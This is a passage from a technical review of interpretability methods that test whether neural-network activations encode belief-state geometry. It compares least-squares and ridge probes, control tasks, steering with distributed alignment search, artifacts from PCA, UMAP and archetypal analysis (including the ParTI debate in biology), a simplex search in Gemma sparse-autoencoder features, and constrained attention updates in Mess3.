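The faint direction in this example is related to the belief, but in sampled data, faint directions unrelated to it also get large weights, because their sample covariance with the target is never exactly zero. Emneby and colleagues show that the typical chance weight is the target's standard deviation divided by the product of √*n* and the direction's standard deviation, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 8,000 inputs, a direction as faint as the one in the table would get a weight of about 45 by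 chance.

### What held-out data can catch

To cross-validate the Mess3 probe, Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20 per cent of inputs and tested it on the other 80 per cent. The fractal still appeared in the held-out inputs, with an error close to that of the full regression. The small gap is unsurprising, because the probe has only 65 adjustable numbers per belief probability and was fitted on more than 17,000 inputs.

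This test shows that the relation between activations and beliefs holds for new inputs, but not that the network uses that relation. A trained network computes its activations from the tokens by fixed rules, so a by-product that no later step uses will appear on new inputs as reliably as a quantity the network depends on.

Emneby and colleagues ran held-out tests on two networks, but the tests revealed the problem in only one. In the language model Llama-2-7B, they probed for people's years of birth, using 8,000 prompts and 4,096 activation values per prompt. At that ratio, least squares would explain about half the variance of an unrelated target. Its error rose from 0.05 on the fitted prompts to 0.38 on held-out ones, while a ridge probe's error hardly changed (0.27 and 0.28). On the original Mess3 network, least squares had a lower error than ridge even on held-out sequences (0.00043 against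 0.0049), so choosing a probe by held-out accuracy would have favored least squares.

When Emneby and colleagues fitted the Mess3 probe to every sequence of one to eight tokens, its error was 0.000095, less than a quarter of the held-out figure. Some of this near-perfect fit is probably overfitting, even though the fit covered all possible inputs. Their probability weighting gives the 39 sequences of one to three tokens 37.5 per cent of the total weight, and 65 adjustable numbers can usually match 39 targets exactly.

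### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe could score well by memorising a label for each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one random label, used in every sentence, and trained the probe to predict those labels. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

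A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point gain in accuracy on the real labels could easily reflect a greater capacity to memorise. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained recurrent layer (96.3 per cent) as on ELMo's second trained layer (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained layer and 31.4 on the trained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained layer.

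A control task for belief geometry would assign a random point in the triangle to each possible sequence of *k* final tokens and fit the probe to those points. Inputs with the same final *k* tokens would share a target, unlike in the label shuffle. If the probe fitted the random points well, the activations and the probe together could express almost any lookup table keyed on those tokens, so a good fit to the real beliefs would be weaker evidence that the activations encode them.

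Hewitt and Liang assumed that success on random labels could only come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its method scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's proposed explanation is that activations can make random labels easier or harder to learn. Likewise, a network that stores its recent tokens cleanly would make a random table of endings easy to fit.

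Two other papers replace the random task with different measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixed random labels reward memorisation, whereas in actual part-of-speech tagging a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. It proposes control functions, which compare a representation with a simplified version of itself. A history baseline similarly compares a network's activations with the last *k* tokens. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, so a probe that needs more data or complexity to reach the same accuracy scores worse. This method doesn't require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity.

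Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives each position in a chain of reasoning its own random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. But a probe that reads a faint but real trace of the belief can pass any of these controls, because they test how the probe achieves its accuracy, not what the network does with the information.

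### Reading a signal and changing it

Brain researchers encountered the difference between reading and use before interpretability researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) gives a simple example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best decoder gives both sensors equally strong weights, although the second contains no brain signal.

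Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a decoder's weights from its activation pattern, which shows where the signal appears in the data. The pattern is the weights multiplied by the data's covariance matrix. For a least-squares probe, this multiplication undoes the division by variance and leaves each direction's covariance with the belief. For the loud and faint directions in the example, the weights of 0.19 and 1,200 become pattern values of 0.76 and 0.000012.

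The same distinction matters for steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The series runs from a direction that corrects for variance within each class, much as least squares does, to the plain difference between the two class averages. They added each direction at a strength that disturbed unrelated text by a fixed amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was either the best probe or a direction closer to the plain difference.

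A plain difference can fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), it perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones, but pushing activations along it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that middle-layer activations in image models that count objects strongly influenced the count, although a probe could barely read it from them. Final-layer activations allowed accurate readings but had no effect on the count.

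### Steering the original Mess3 network

Emneby and colleagues ran the intervention missing from the 2024 work. They recorded activations from Shai and colleagues' trained network at the final layer normalisation, just before the unembedding, and fitted a least-squares probe and ridge probes with a range of penalties. To steer with a probe, they made the smallest edit to the activation that changed the probe's output by a chosen amount. They started from three beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, and steered toward 496 evenly spaced targets. They measured steering error by comparing the network's next-token probabilities with those the target belief implies.

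Distributed alignment search (DAS), also used for reference, finds directions by their effect on the output. It replaces the part of an activation that lies in a candidate plane with the same part from another input, and adjusts the plane until the output matches the other input's belief.

| Method | Error in recovered beliefs | Steering error | Variance along the directions | Angle to DAS plane |
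|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge with the lowest steering error | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

The least-squares probe produced a near-perfect simplex, but steering with it barely changed the network's output. Steering with the ridge probe mostly worked correctly, but its simplex was visibly distorted, as was the simplex from a linear readout of the DAS plane. Emneby and colleagues fitted each probe to beliefs alone and used interventions only to choose among the ridge penalties, so it is informative that the best probe was fairly close to DAS. Two random planes in 64 dimensions are usually more than 80 degrees apart by the same measure.

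A single direction with a variance of about 10^−18 holds 91.5 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Because that variance is so small, the direction supplies less than a billionth of the variation in the probe's reading. Its variance may be little more than rounding error, since layer normalisation subtracts the average of the 64 numbers and so removes all variation along one direction. The fine detail in the picture must come from the remaining 8.5 per cent of the squared weight, where the average variance is still only about 10^−7.

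Emneby and colleagues also tested whether directions with no effect individually might have one in combination. They restricted DAS to the seven directions that account for over 99.9 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight, and found nothing that changed the output. Squared weight is a poor guide to which directions produce the picture, so this search doesn't cover every direction that contributes detail. Refitting the probe while adding directions in order of decreasing variance would show at what variance the detail appears, and interventions could then target the directions that add it.

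The birth-year experiment gave similar results on a network of realistic size. Emneby and colleagues replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the least-squares direction, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. It fell to 7.1 with ridge and 6.4 with DAS. Even DAS gave only partial control, leaving about half the error.

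### What the failed steering does not show

The steering result applies to the directions used to produce the published picture, and does not show that the network ignores beliefs. The ridge probe and the DAS plane explain about 97 or 98 per cent of the variance in the beliefs, and edits along them change the predictions roughly as a change of belief should. Least squares gains most of the last few per cent from directions that hardly affect the output.

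*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains how deleting a probe's direction can change nothing even when the network depends on the value the probe reads. This happens if an activation stores the value twice, and the probe reads one copy while the network reads the other. Jiang deleted probe directions in several kinds of sequence model, and in every case tested, a new probe recovered the original accuracy. In one pretrained model, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting it lowered task accuracy by 0.02 per cent. Jiang then deleted more directions, one at a time, until no linear probe could read the value, and the model lost almost all its ability to do the task.

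The edits also act on the activation after the final layer normalisation, which no later position reads. They can therefore test whether a direction affects the current prediction, but not whether the network carries a belief forward to later predictions. In Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities contain the same information, so successful steering at this point shows that the ridge plane controls the prediction, but not whether the network computes that prediction by updating a belief.

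Success with DAS also needs some caution. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that methods of this kind can link one direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that moves the output. In one language model, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule the model does not follow. They used maps slightly more flexible than the rotations Emneby and colleagues used for DAS, but they prove that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions. This problem is unlikely to explain the DAS result on Mess3, because a network that predicts well must already separate the beliefs along the directions that set its output. The ridge probe also found a similar plane without training on interventions.

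### Whether the method favours loud directions

The smallest edit that changes a probe's reading by a given amount depends heavily on the size of the probe's weights. In the example of the loud and faint directions, the smallest edit that raises the least-squares probe's reading of the belief in A by 0.5 moves the faint coordinate by 0.0004 and barely changes the loud one. For the ridge probe, the smallest such edit moves the loud coordinate by 2.6. The ridge edit is more than 6,000 times as large, so it is no surprise that it changes the output more.

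Enlarging the least-squares edit to match would not make the comparison fair, because it would push the faint coordinate about 26,000 standard deviations from its normal range, where the network's response is poor evidence of its usual behaviour. Editing along the probe's activation pattern is a better alternative. Raising the reading by 0.5 this way moves the loud coordinate by 2.4 and the faint one by 0.00004. This is nearly the same edit as with ridge, although it starts from the same least-squares probe. The Mess3 probe would probably steer much better this way, so its failure comes partly from the rule that turned weights into an edit.

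*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, that adding probe weights to activations is a "type mismatch". A probe maps an activation to a number, and using it as a displacement requires choosing how to measure distance, usually Euclidean distance. The paper's alternative is to find the edit that changes the model's output distribution least while moving the probe's value to its target.

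The preference for high-variance directions is easier to defend when the edits stay within a coordinate's natural range. Emneby and colleagues also swapped individual coordinates between inputs, which moves each one only as far as it normally varies. A low-variance coordinate can then affect the output only if the rest of the network amplifies it strongly. If the output barely changes, the coordinate's normal variation contributes little to the prediction. This explains why low-variance directions have little effect at the last step, where only the unembedding follows, but an earlier layer might amplify them.

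High variance along a direction is not enough for steering to work. In Llama-2-7B, the highest-variance direction had about 6,700 times the variance of the best ridge direction, but the ridge probe gave it little weight. As the penalty grows, each direction's ridge weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, which is zero for a high-variance direction unrelated to the target. Instead of using variance, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, directly measured how sensitive the output is to each direction. Restricting probes to the most sensitive directions improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent across four language models and reduced detection accuracy by only 3 per cent.

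*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) deliberately uses unpenalised regression to steer molecular properties, because the geometry of the probe vector is part of its method. This choice would hardly matter if all directions had equal variance, because ridge would shrink every weight by the same factor, but in the Mess3 network the variances differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Why the steerable simplex looks distorted

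Even a network that predicts perfectly should show some of the distortion, because Mess3 beliefs are linear in the output probabilities but not in the logits. Park and colleagues show that a straight line between two activations at this stage emphasises outcomes that are plausible at both ends, whereas a straight line between the two probability distributions mixes them.

An ideal observer who is as certain as possible of state A has the belief (0.989, 0.0055, 0.0055). The midpoint between this belief and that of an observer equally certain of B is (0.497, 0.497, 0.0055). Averaging the two observers' logits instead gives next-token probabilities of (0.418, 0.418, 0.164), which correspond to the belief (0.462, 0.462, 0.076). The path traced by interpolating between the logits therefore bends inward, away from the side of the triangle. At the halfway point, the mean squared error in the predicted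 probabilities is about 0.001, similar to the steering errors that remained for ridge and DAS.

This bend doesn't explain all of the distortion, because even a linear readout of ideal logits, with its error of 0.001 to 0.002, recovers the beliefs more accurately than DAS or ridge did. The ridge penalty can suppress moderately faint directions that the network uses, but DAS has no such penalty and its picture was distorted too. The network may also base its predictions on an approximate belief, such as one computed from the last three or four tokens. Fitting the correct beliefs from the network's own logits would help separate these explanations. If the result matched the DAS picture, the distortion would come from the output rather than the choice of plane.

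The network might still use the precise geometry in earlier layers. Later positions read from those layers through attention, so a belief could be strongly represented there and only weakly represented by the final normalisation. Shai and colleagues recovered the Mess3 geometry from individual layers before the last, but with unpenalised probes. Repeating the comparison at those layers, with edits at one position and measurements at the next few, would test whether the network uses the fine detail of the geometry to update its predictions.

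## Unsupervised embeddings and simplex fitting

Most of the controls so far need a known hidden process. Ordinary text doesn't provide one, so researchers have to use unsupervised methods to look for shapes in the activations alone. Most of these methods favour directions in which the activations vary a lot, which avoids one weakness of least-squares probes. Piotrowski and colleagues used one such method, principal component analysis, to recover the Mess3 geometry. But each method tends toward certain shapes, and can produce them from data with no belief structure.

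### Arches from smooth data

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. It uses only variances and covariances, so very different datasets can have the same components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a set of clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all with the same principal components.

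Data that change gradually give components shaped like waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. If the steps vary in many more dimensions than there are steps, the walk's coordinate on component *k* at step *t* of *n* is proportional to

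cos(π*kt*/*n*),

and component *k* accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance. The first component therefore has 61 per cent and the second 15 per cent, however many dimensions there are. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The walk seems to follow a smooth arch, although every step was random. Researchers often decide which components to keep by shuffling each feature separately and comparing the component variances before and after. The arch would pass this test because shuffling destroys the smoothness that produced it.

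Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks that lose a fixed share of their position at each step, which is the fading-memory rule with random inputs. These walks start out like free ones, but once they run for much longer than their memory lasts, the variance spreads over many components and the arch disappears. A fading memory of Mess3 would not produce this kind of arch, because three tokens allow movement in only two dimensions. A language model with thousands of tokens and dimensions comes much closer to meeting the conditions of the proof.

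An arch can also come from a real ordering. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes. They compressed the larger distances, because disagreement is most informative about members who vote alike. Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match the given ones as closely as possible, then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

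Their explanation places the members of one party at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1. With exact distances, scaling would return the line. With compressed distances, the two coordinates of a member at position *x* are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(*x* − ½)) and cos(6.39(*x* − ½)).

The first coordinate rises along nearly the whole line, while the second rises and then falls, so the line bends into a horseshoe. The order of members along the curve was meaningful and broadly agreed with published ratings of how liberal they were. But the second dimension within each party was a by-product of compressing the distances.

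The same by-product could mislead a search for beliefs. Beliefs about a two-state process lie on a line segment, but a method that gives less weight to long distances can bend that segment into a horseshoe. The horseshoe's two ends and turning point could look like the corners of a triangle, suggesting a third hidden state that does not exist.

### Clusters from sampling density

Diffusion maps and UMAP both build a graph of neighbouring points. In a diffusion map, the link between two points weakens rapidly with distance, and a random walk follows the links. The coordinates are the patterns that fade most slowly as the walk continues. For evenly spaced points on a line, these patterns are cosine waves, so the arch appears again. The walk rarely crosses a thinly sampled region, so the leading coordinate tends to split the data there.

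UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that linked points stay together and others move apart. Even in pure noise, chance variations in density can turn into visible clumps, especially with few neighbours.

Sampling can produce much stronger clumps in belief experiments. Recording every position of all length-eight Mess3 sequences gives at least 27 copies of each of the 363 contexts of one to five tokens. All 15 nearest neighbours of such a point are copies of itself, so UMAP tends to pull each set of copies into its own clump. Keeping one copy of each context removes this problem. Sampling contexts by their natural frequency creates a different problem. Mess3 tends to repeat tokens, so most points lie near the corners of the belief triangle, and an embedding may show three clusters even though the beliefs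 form a fractal.

The results of principal component analysis also depend on sampling. A well-known plot of European genetic variation resembles a map of Europe, but a sample of mostly Spaniards would have given a distorted map of Spain.

### Corners from any cloud

Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, finds the corners of a simplex directly. The researcher chooses the number of corners. The method makes each corner a weighted average of data points and approximates each data point by a weighted average of the corners. The weights on the corners are the point's barycentric coordinates, which give its position within the simplex. These weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they have the form of a belief state whatever the data are.

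One check is to compare the area of the fitted triangle with the area of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The table gives the ratio of the two areas for the largest triangle that fits inside the hull.

| Data | Triangle's share of the hull |
|---|---|
| Points spread evenly over a disc | 41% |
| Arch from a random walk | 75% |
| Long-run Mess3 beliefs | 100% |
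| Fading memory of three tokens, ρ = 0.5 | 100% |

The ratio can distinguish a triangle from a disc, but it can't show whether the triangle encodes beliefs or a record of tokens, because the embeddings of three tokens would also score 100 per cent.

Another useful check is to refit on fresh samples and see whether the corners stay in place. Corners fitted to a disc should move from one sample to the next, because a disc has no preferred corners, while the corners of the arch and of the token triangles would stay. Stable corners are therefore evidence of some structure, but not necessarily of beliefs. Beliefs also need not form a shape with corners. The beliefs of the Bloch Walk lie in a disc, and archetypal analysis would still return as many corners as the researcher asked for.

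### Triangles in biology

Biologists have debated for more than a decade what triangles in high-dimensional data mean. Pareto task inference (ParTI) assumes that no organism can be best at everything. *ParTIpy* (2026), which presents current software for the method, gives the example of finches, whose beaks can't be ideal for both cracking seeds and picking insects. Suppose each task has one ideal set of traits and performance falls with distance from it. With three tasks, the ideals form a triangle. An organism outside the triangle could move closer to all three ideals at once, so natural selection should leave only organisms inside it.

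To test for this, ParTI reduces the data to a few principal components and fits a triangle or a shape with more corners. It then shuffles each trait among the organisms and repeats the fit. The fitted shape counts as significant if it matches the hull better than at least 95 per cent of the shapes from shuffled data do.

*Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (Sun and Zhang, 2021) applied the test to simulated organisms whose traits had never been under selection. The table gives the share of 100 simulated datasets in which ParTI found a significant shape. A valid test would find a significant shape in about 5 per cent of them.

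| Simulated data | Significant results |
|---|---|
| 100 species related by a random family tree | 75% |
| 100 species, all equally related | 0% |
| 1,000 individuals in three subpopulations | over 95% |
| The same, with ten times as much migration | 0% |
| 1,000 unrelated individuals, one analysis | 4% |
| The same, with 40 analyses to choose from | 81% |

Related organisms inherit similar traits, so they fall into groups, and three groups in a plane usually form a triangle. Shuffling the traits breaks up the groups as well as the triangle, so the real data look unusual by comparison. The result in the last row has a different cause, which is that Sun and Zhang tried ten cutoffs for discarding traits, each in several ways, and counted a dataset as positive if any of the analyses was significant.

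A false positive can still have meaningful labels at its corners. In 72 of the 75 false positives from family trees, every corner had its own distinctive features, although those features had also evolved at random. In real data, ParTI found a triangle in the gene activity of 1,484 yeast strains, each missing one gene, with corners linked to mitochondria, carbohydrate metabolism and protein synthesis. It also found a triangle with similar corners in 1,484 repeat measurements of a single normal strain.

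Several of ParTI's developers called the criticism "baseless" in their reply, Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2021), *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*. They introduced a stricter control, SibSwap, that shuffles each trait only among sibling species. The shuffled data keep the family groups, so a triangle that comes from those groups also appears in the shuffled data and is no longer significant. Two published triangles remained significant, one for ammonite shells (p = 0.012) and one for the body mass and lifespan of mammals (p = 0.024). Under a similar shuffle within subpopulations, the triangle that Sun and Zhang had simulated was not significant (p = 0.09), but one from brain tumours was (p < 0.001).

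Adler and colleagues suggest that the repeat measurements in the yeast data came from slightly different growing conditions, so the triangle they form might reflect real adaptive responses. They also note that the 703 strains that differed clearly from normal yeast showed no significant triangle. They reply that choosing among 40 analyses would inflate false positives in any method, and that they published only results that held up under different reasonable choices.

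"Baseless" is too strong, because in simulated evolution SibSwap rejects triangles that ParTI's original shuffle accepts, which confirms that the original test fails when species are related. The reply is more convincing about the triangles that passed the new control. Even for those, Adler and colleagues warn that other kinds of structure in the data can produce such shapes without forming clusters.

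### Token contexts have a family tree

A fading memory sorts contexts into nested groups, which form a tree much like the family tree of species. With three tokens, the tree's three main branches form a triangle. A test that shuffled each activation coordinate separately among contexts would break up the branches and give a significant result for the triangle, as ParTI did with family trees.

Contexts at positions 50 and 51 of the same text share their first 50 tokens, and usually their topic and style. A thousand positions from one document therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations. Sun and Zhang mention a similar risk for measurements of single cells that lie close together in time. Shuffles and held-out tests should treat the document, rather than the position, as the unit.

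The equivalent of SibSwap would shuffle each coordinate only among contexts that share their last *k* tokens. If the shuffled activations fit a triangle equally well, grouping by recent tokens is enough to explain the fit. Researchers could repeat this for several values of *k*. *Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass* (2024) similarly varies how it defines siblings among 1,345 species, using common ancestors at dates from 355 to 20 million years ago. That result would not disprove that the activations represent beliefs, though, because belief updating also groups contexts by their recent tokens. Exact matches of several tokens are rare in ordinary text, so a control for a language model might need looser groups, such as contexts with the same current token.

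### Looking for simplexes in Gemma

Levinson applied simplex fitting to a language model, Gemma-2-9B, starting with a sparse autoencoder that describes the model's layer-20 activations using 16,384 features. Each feature, when active, adds its own direction to the reconstructed activation. Levinson sorted these directions into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that the directions in each group lay close to a shared low-dimensional space.

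Levinson then ran web text through the model, isolated each group's contribution to the activations, and fitted simplexes with two to seven corners to it. The fitting tool, AANet, is a neural-network version of archetypal analysis that can also follow curved shapes. A group became a candidate if adding corners improved the fit sharply up to some number, at least three, and little after that. This gave 13 candidates with 4 to 26 features each. Eleven had three corners and two had four.

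Levinson first tested the pipeline on a small transformer trained on five merged processes, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. Each process had a matching cluster of features, and a linear regression on held-out data measured how well that cluster predicted the process's belief states. The R² values were 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the Mess3 copies and 0.58 and 0.55 for the Bloch Walks, averaging 0.61. A sixth cluster matched none of the processes. The transformer predicted the next token correctly only 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing among the 432 tokens.

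The pipeline can thus separate five overlapping sources without seeing their beliefs, but the scores are weaker evidence that it finds the beliefs themselves. In Mess3 at its 2024 settings, the latest token alone explains about 80 per cent of the variance in beliefs, so a baseline using only the current sub-tokens might do as well on some of these processes. Levinson's plots show the activations clearly separating the sub-tokens. The scores also come from the best of many combinations of settings, and choosing that combination presumably required the known beliefs, which are not available for Gemma.

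### The tiling artifact

A simplex in Gemma could come from what Levinson calls tiling, in which separate features cover different regions. Suppose one feature responds to instructions, another to advertising and a third to legal text. If only one is active at a time, their contributions to the activations form three separate groups, and AANet will fit a triangle to them even if the model doesn't represent any mixture of the three.

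Tiling can also accompany a real belief geometry. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes single features as each capturing one part of a larger structure. In Levinson's toy model, separate features were active in different regions of the true belief geometry. A simplex therefore can't be dismissed just because each feature covers one region.

To look for mixtures, Levinson used the barycentric coordinates to predict the log-probability that Gemma gave to each of 50 possible next tokens. For each token, Levinson compared these predictions with those from the activation of the group's best single feature, reasoning that if the features were only tiling, that feature would already contain all the predictive information. Levinson ran the test separately on contexts near the corners of the simplex and on contexts in its interior.

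Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of the test, and none of the three random groups of features passed either version. The caption of one table in the paper mentions a random group that passed on interior contexts, but the table's results show none. The table gives the share of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates predicted better than the best feature.

| Group | Features | Near corners | Interior |
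|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| Best random group | 17 to 51 | 22% | 0% |

The improvements were moderate. For group 512_181, R² near the corners rose from 0.54 with the best feature to 0.61 with the coordinates. For 512_229, it rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The weakest passing result was the interior one for 512_229, whose p-value of 0.003 would not remain significant after correcting for testing 13 groups in two ways.

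Several tiling features can pass the test together, although Levinson concludes that passing rules out tiling. Suppose three features are never active at the same time and mark three types of text, in which a certain token has log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 respectively. If the types are equally common, the best single feature explains 75 per cent of the variance in log-probability, because it can separate only one type from the other two. The simplex coordinates identify all three types and explain 100 per cent, although no context is a mixture of types. Passing does show that one feature is not enough.

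A stricter predictor to compare against would be a label for the nearest corner, which contains everything that pure tiling provides. If the coordinates still predicted better than this label, the position between the corners would matter. Contexts that fall in the interior of the simplex already come closer to testing this, because pure tiling should put few points there. But two unrelated features that happen to be active together also produce an interior point, so it would be useful to compare against a regression on all the group's features as well.

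Levinson interprets the corners of group 768_596 as third-person, first-person and second-person language, and highlights the group as the only one supported by both prediction and steering. Near each corner, one feature supplies 97 to 100 per cent of the group's total activation, which is what tiling would produce. Automatic descriptions of these features mention programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, which do not obviously correspond to grammatical person. On interior contexts, the coordinates had no predictive power (R² = −0.003), while the best feature reached an R² of 0.093.

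### Tests that the random groups also passed

Levinson made the random groups by dividing the same features at random into groups with the same range of sizes, and kept the three that passed the geometric screening. Two of the other tests did not distinguish them from the candidates. One compared next-token predictions across and within corners. All three random groups also passed it, two of them with higher ratios than 12 of the candidates. The candidate with the highest ratio, 768_140, failed both versions of the barycentric test.

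The other test was steering. A language model wrote a description of each corner, and a group qualified only if a second model could match enough real text to at least two of its corners. Levinson then pushed Gemma's activations toward a corner and asked the second model whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. Each group's reported score is its best across three strengths and three ways of applying the push. The eight qualifying candidates scored from 0.118 to 0.419. The random groups scored from 0.150 to 0.358, and the best of them scored higher than seven of the eight candidates.

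Group 768_596 passed the barycentric test and had the highest steering score. This agreement is less remarkable than it sounds, because the other four groups that passed the barycentric test did not qualify for steering and so could not have succeeded at both. One of the group's corners was hard to recognise even in unsteered text, where the second model identified it only 7 per cent of the time. Nearly four fifths of the contexts near any corner were near that one, and Levinson thinks it may be a default state. Steering worked mainly between the other two corners, so the evidence supports a line more than a triangle.

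### How much three random groups can show

The barycentric result of five passes against none is the best evidence in the study, but three random groups are too few to make it convincing. If candidates and random groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 passed, all five would be candidates with probability

(13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ÷ (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 0.29.

With nine random groups and no passes, this probability would fall just below 5 per cent. With three random groups, even a true pass rate of 60 per cent would give no passes about 6 per cent of the time.

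The p-values below 10^−15 do not make up for the small number of groups. With 50 tokens, the smallest p-value the test can give is 2^−50, just under 10^−15. A p-value that small means only that the coordinates did better on every token. All 50 comparisons use the same contexts and the same fitted simplex, so they are not independent. They measure how consistent the result is within one group, but not how often another group would pass by chance.

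The test was also harder for the random groups to pass. They contained 51, 47 and 17 features, and the coordinates had to perform better than the best single feature in the group. Two of the three groups had more features than any candidate, so their best feature was chosen from a larger pool. Using random groups the same size as the candidates would remove this difference.

Levinson also points out that 13 real groups passed the geometric screening, but only three random ones did. That difference is less likely to be chance, but the clustering step could explain it. Clustering groups features that share a low-dimensional space, and random grouping does not, so the real groups should fit low-dimensional shapes better whatever they represent. A closer null model would run features from an untrained network, or from a model trained on shuffled text, through the whole pipeline, including the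 clustering.

Choosing the settings and the definition of a pass in advance would prevent the problem behind Sun and Zhang's 81 per cent. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, did this for a different geometric prediction about a smaller Gemma model. Richards fixed the design, analysis and minimum effect that would count before looking at the measurements to be analysed. The result went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

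## Predictions that separate learned beliefs from the null models

A prediction made before looking at the activations is most useful when the null models predict a different result. Researchers can calculate such predictions for a network trained on a known process. The predictions tested so far cover how quickly attention decreases with distance, how many dimensions the activations fill, and how a shape changes size as evidence accumulates.

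### What one attention layer can add up

Exact belief updating is recursive. Each new token updates a belief that already combines all the earlier tokens, so its effect depends on them. Attention works in parallel. It multiplies the value vector from each position so far by that position's attention weight and adds up the results. In the first layer, a value vector can depend only on its own token and position, because no information has yet moved between positions. A single attention step therefore cannot perform the exact update.

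Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what belief updating looks like under this restriction. Their constrained update treats each past token as if the observer had seen nothing else. For a token that arrived *n* places back, the calculation is:

1. Start from the belief before any tokens, π, and update it on that token alone.
2. Let the hidden state move *n* more times without looking at any further tokens.
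3. Subtract π, which leaves the correction due to that token.

The constrained belief is π plus all the corrections. In Mess3, let *x* be the probability of moving to each of the other states and α the probability that a state emits its own token. Each move of the hidden state multiplies any deviation from the uniform belief by 1 − 3*x*, so

constrained belief = π + the sum over *n* of (1 − 3*x*)^*n* × (*e*(*zₙ*) − π),

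where *zₙ* is the token *n* places back and *e*(*z*) is the belief after seeing only *z*.

Piotrowski and colleagues examined the setting *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6 most closely. In this setting, the belief after a single A is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so a current A contributes a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) to π. If a B follows, the correction from the A is multiplied by 0.55, which gives (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). Adding this and the B's own correction to π gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127).

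| Tokens seen | Constrained update | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| A, A | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) |
| A, B | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |
| A, A, A | (0.827, 0.086, 0.086) | (0.789, 0.106, 0.106) |
| A, A, B | (0.427, 0.486, 0.086) | (0.383, 0.463, 0.154) |

The exact update gives a second A less weight because the first made it more likely, while the constrained update gives both full weight. After a long run of As, the constrained value for state A approaches 0.926 and the exact belief approaches 0.818. Over all sequences, the constrained values also form a fractal, but it differs from the belief fractal. With the 2024 Mess3 parameters, the discrepancy is much larger, and after two As in a row the constrained value for state A is 1.29, which is too large to be a probability.

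### Predictions inside the network

Piotrowski and colleagues then matched each term of the sum to an attention weight multiplied by a value vector. This fixes several details of the network:

- The attention that later positions pay to a given token falls by a factor of 1 − 3*x* with each further step, whatever the tokens are.
- The value vectors point toward the three corners of a triangle, one per token, and are shorter at positions that receive more attention.
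- The activations between the attention step and the rest of the layer form the constrained fractal.

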